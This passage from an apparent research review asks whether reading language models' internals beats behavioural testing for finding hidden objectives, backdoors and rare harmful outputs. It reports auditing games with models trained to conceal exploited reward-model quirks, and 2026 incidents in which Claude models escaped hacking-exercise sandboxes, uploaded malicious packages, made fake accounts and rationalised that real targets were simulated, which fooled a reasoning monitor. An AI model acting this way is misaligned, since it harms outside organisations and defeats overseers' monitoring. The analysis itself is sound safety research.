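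Importance sampling and extrapolation both beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did better of the two. It requires access to the weights, but not an understanding of what the network is doing. Extrapolation also depends on the rare output being an extreme case of normal behaviour. A backdoor that activates only on a secret phrase doesn't meet that condition, so activations from ordinary inputs would give no hint of it. A search through the weights could also miss it.

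Both approaches have progressed since then. Erik Jones and colleagues, in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), measured the probability that each of many prompts would draw out a harmful response and extrapolated from the highest values. They could forecast the behaviour of real language models over up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested, without examining activations. Hilton's group at the Alignment Research Center studied much smaller networks, hoping to explain them completely. In early 2026 it published a collection of these called AlgZoo, but it could explain only parts of a network with 432 weights that finds the second-largest of ten numbers. Estimates based on understanding are therefore still far from working on any model that people use.

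### Hidden objectives

The best-known comparison for dangerous tendencies is a game in which researchers gave a model a secret aim and asked others to find it. Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues describe it in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a second network that scores their answers. The researchers invented 52 quirks of reward models, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate, and trained a Claude model on made-up documents describing them as real. The model learned to exploit these quirks, including some it had never practised exploiting, and the researchers trained it not to admit this.

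Four teams then had three days to find out what was wrong with the model:

| Teams | Access | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Three teams | Weights, activations and training data | All found the hidden objective |
| One team | Queries only | Did not find it |

The losing team had neither the training data nor the weights, so we can't tell from the game which of them mattered. A sparse autoencoder helped two of the three winning teams, one of which found a feature linked to the supposed quirks of reward models and traced it to the documents. But the third won without an autoencoder, and all three searched the training data, where the objective was written out in plain English. With only four teams, skill and luck may also have affected the result.

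Marks and colleagues later tried more methods on the same model. One of the simplest was to have the model write the user's side of the conversation. Its training to conceal what it had learned applied mainly to its own replies, so text it wrote as the user could reveal it. AI agents have since done such audits. An agent that Trenton Bricken and colleagues built at Anthropic in 2025 found the objective in 13 per cent of attempts. The rate rose to 42 per cent when another agent pooled the results of many investigations.

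*AuditBench* (2026), by Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues, allows a better comparison. It has 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as opposing AI regulation or being loyal to a country. All of them deny the behaviour when asked. The same AI investigator audits each model with different sets of tools, so any difference in success is due to the tools.

The investigator did best with black-box tools, especially one that had other models write many varied prompts for the model under investigation. Tools that read the activations sometimes helped. Several tools produced useful evidence on their own but didn't improve the investigator's results, perhaps because it didn't use them or couldn't separate the useful output from the rest. Better investigators may make better use of these tools. Models that had learned their behaviour from documents were also easier to expose than those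 that had learned it from examples. Since Marks and colleagues relied heavily on documents, their game was probably easier than finding an aim that a model had picked up in ordinary training.

Anthropic reports two cases in which training produced misbehaviour by accident and researchers studied it with natural language autoencoders, which describe a model's activations in English. Claude Mythos Preview had cheated on a training task, and the descriptions indicated that it was considering how to avoid detection. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and the descriptions helped researchers find the training data responsible. People had already noticed the behaviour in both cases. The descriptions suggested a motive for the cheating and a cause for the language switching, though a direct search of the training data might also have found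 that cause.

### The cybersecurity incidents of 2026

The most serious attempt to judge a commercial model's conduct from its internals followed a series of real break-ins. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had gained access to the systems of three organisations during hacking exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. Anthropic first judged the incidents to be closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because the models' written reasoning kept describing the targets as simulated.

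In its September assessment, Anthropic withdrew that judgement and now blamed biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to suit what it is already doing, and recklessness in pursuing a task. The assessment drew on several methods, including readings of activations, but the dates suggest that this is not a clear case of internal evidence changing a judgement. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) had already named both failures on 31 August, while describing the inspection of the models' internal states as still under way.

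Most of the evidence came from rerunning the models. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that most Python software is installed from. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and the model used a password leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. Researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the tool outputs from the incident, one at a time, and the copies judged 79 per cent of them to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised signs that the systems were real in about 1 per cent of its actions.

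The researchers also edited the record shortly before the point where the model settled on the upload, then let it continue. Adding stronger evidence that the internet was real raised the share of runs in which the model said it was real from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the share in which it acted outside its sandbox stayed at about 45 per cent. What the model wrote about the internet therefore had little to do with whether it acted. Only a flat statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload it in 22 per cent of runs.

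These experiments can't show whether the model was sincerely mistaken, so Anthropic examined the model's activations. It used natural language autoencoders and the template lens (T-lens), which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word.

| Reading of Mythos 5 | Result |
|---|---|
| Words such as "perhaps" active while it wrote that its surroundings were simulated | 11.6% of token positions, against 8.2% in comparable text |
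| Descriptions saying "this is real" during actions it called simulated | 44 of 234 actions (19%) |
| Descriptions of rationalising in answers that denied harm | 103 of 2,430 answers (4%) |

All three results are weak evidence of unstated doubt. The first difference is small. The 19 per cent is hard to interpret without knowing how often the word "real" appears in descriptions of other actions. One description mentions "a real Stripe Checkout page", which could just mean that the page had loaded. As for the 4 per cent, Anthropic admits that a phrase such as "building a justification for continuing" may only describe the text, since the model was writing out an argument and would probably have continued.

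The evidence on a second model, an unreleased research model that had broken into an outside company's system, had a better control. In 210 answers, the model said it would not attack a real target but carried on with its task anyway. Activation readings showed a stable sign of rationalising in 10 of these answers, and in none of the answers where it accepted that the target was real and stopped. They also showed a consistent sign at one point in the original run, after the model had established that its internet access was real. Elsewhere in its reasoning, they showed no hidden belief that its surroundings were real. Anthropic called the results for Mythos 5 inconclusive on their own, and said it trusted written reasoning and answers to questions more than activation readings or edited reruns.

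The UK AI Security Institute reached much the same verdict on Mythos 5 without reporting any readings of the model's activations. It examined a separate incident in July, in which the model submitted malicious code to a real developer's project and created fake accounts to press for the code's approval. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) edited the summary of earlier work that the model relied on in a long task. With 16 edits indicating that the developer was a real person unconnected with the test, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm someone, but it continued the attack in every run when it resumed the task. In 3 of 25 further runs, it continued the attack even though the summary contained a section with instructions not to.

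Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that models gave about the developer, all of which supported the conclusion that the developer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 inferred that the project's owner was an AI because the project had a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, though many human programmers have such files. Mythos 5 used these arguments more often than less capable Claude models did, so incompetence is an unlikely explanation. The institute called this "motivated reasoning". It had the models' full written reasoning, which most outsiders never see, but acknowledged that it couldn't verify whether that reasoning was faithful.

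So establishing that Mythos 5 was biased and reckless didn't require looking at its internals. The internals are relevant to whether it had doubts it didn't write down, but they don't settle that question, which may not have a single answer. A model could represent a web page as real at one point and call it simulated at the next, with no settled belief that connects the two. Anthropic says its own researchers disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

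Internal evidence hadn't prevented the incidents either. In its system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic had reported signs in the model's activations that it recognised some reckless actions as transgressive, but rated its behaviour in tests as roughly comparable to that of the earlier Opus 4.8. The company later said that its audits before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. Hiding the model's reasoning from the monitor would have been a much simpler way to improve monitoring. A monitor that read the reasoning flagged about 1 per cent of the model's actions in the PyPI incident, because it accepted the model's talk of a simulation. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half.

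Answering one question from the incidents, why newer models did better, still seems to require looking inside them. The institute ran eight models through 100 simulated exercises, and Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, compared with 0.3 per cent for its successor, Mythos 5.1. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic suggested in October that better alignment training had contributed to such improvements, while the institute couldn't rule out that the newer models had recognised a test. Anthropic has some evidence for its view, because a version of Mythos 5 trained on more tasks that teach a model when to stop showed less biased reasoning. A direct check would be to suppress the newer models' recognition of tests and run the exercises again, as developers have done with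 earlier models, but this can't be done through queries alone.

### The comparison that is missing

| Case | Behaviour alone | What internals added | Cheaper method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstated facts | Answer missing from 1,000 tries | Probe ranked it first | Written reasoning recovers some |
| Circular addition | No visible progress | General method already forming | None known, but the measures needed the finished network |
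| Largest of four numbers | Exact accuracy by trying every input | A much shorter proof | Random sampling, without certainty |
| Rare outputs | Usually none seen | Estimate of their probability | Importance sampling did better, using weights |
| Hidden objective | Query-only team failed | Features led to the documents | Searching the training data |
| AuditBench | Best results came from black-box tools | Help in some cases | Varied prompts |
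| Mythos 5 incidents | Bias and recklessness | Weak signs of unstated doubt | Edited reruns gave the main verdict |

Nobody has yet tested, on faults that weren't planted, how investigators who can look inside the network compare with otherwise identical investigators who can't. Marks and colleagues gave the winning teams the training data as well as the weights. *AuditBench* tests the tools separately, but its behaviours are planted. In the incident assessments, the same researchers used all the evidence together.

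A fair trial would give two equally skilled groups the same time, money and training data, but give only one of them access to the models' activations. Both groups would examine models before release, including some that later turned out well, so that false alarms counted too. The organisers would then score each group's predictions against what the models went on to do. This would take years and many models. Developers could start with a much easier test, in which investigators record their verdict and their confidence in it before and after seeing any internal readings.
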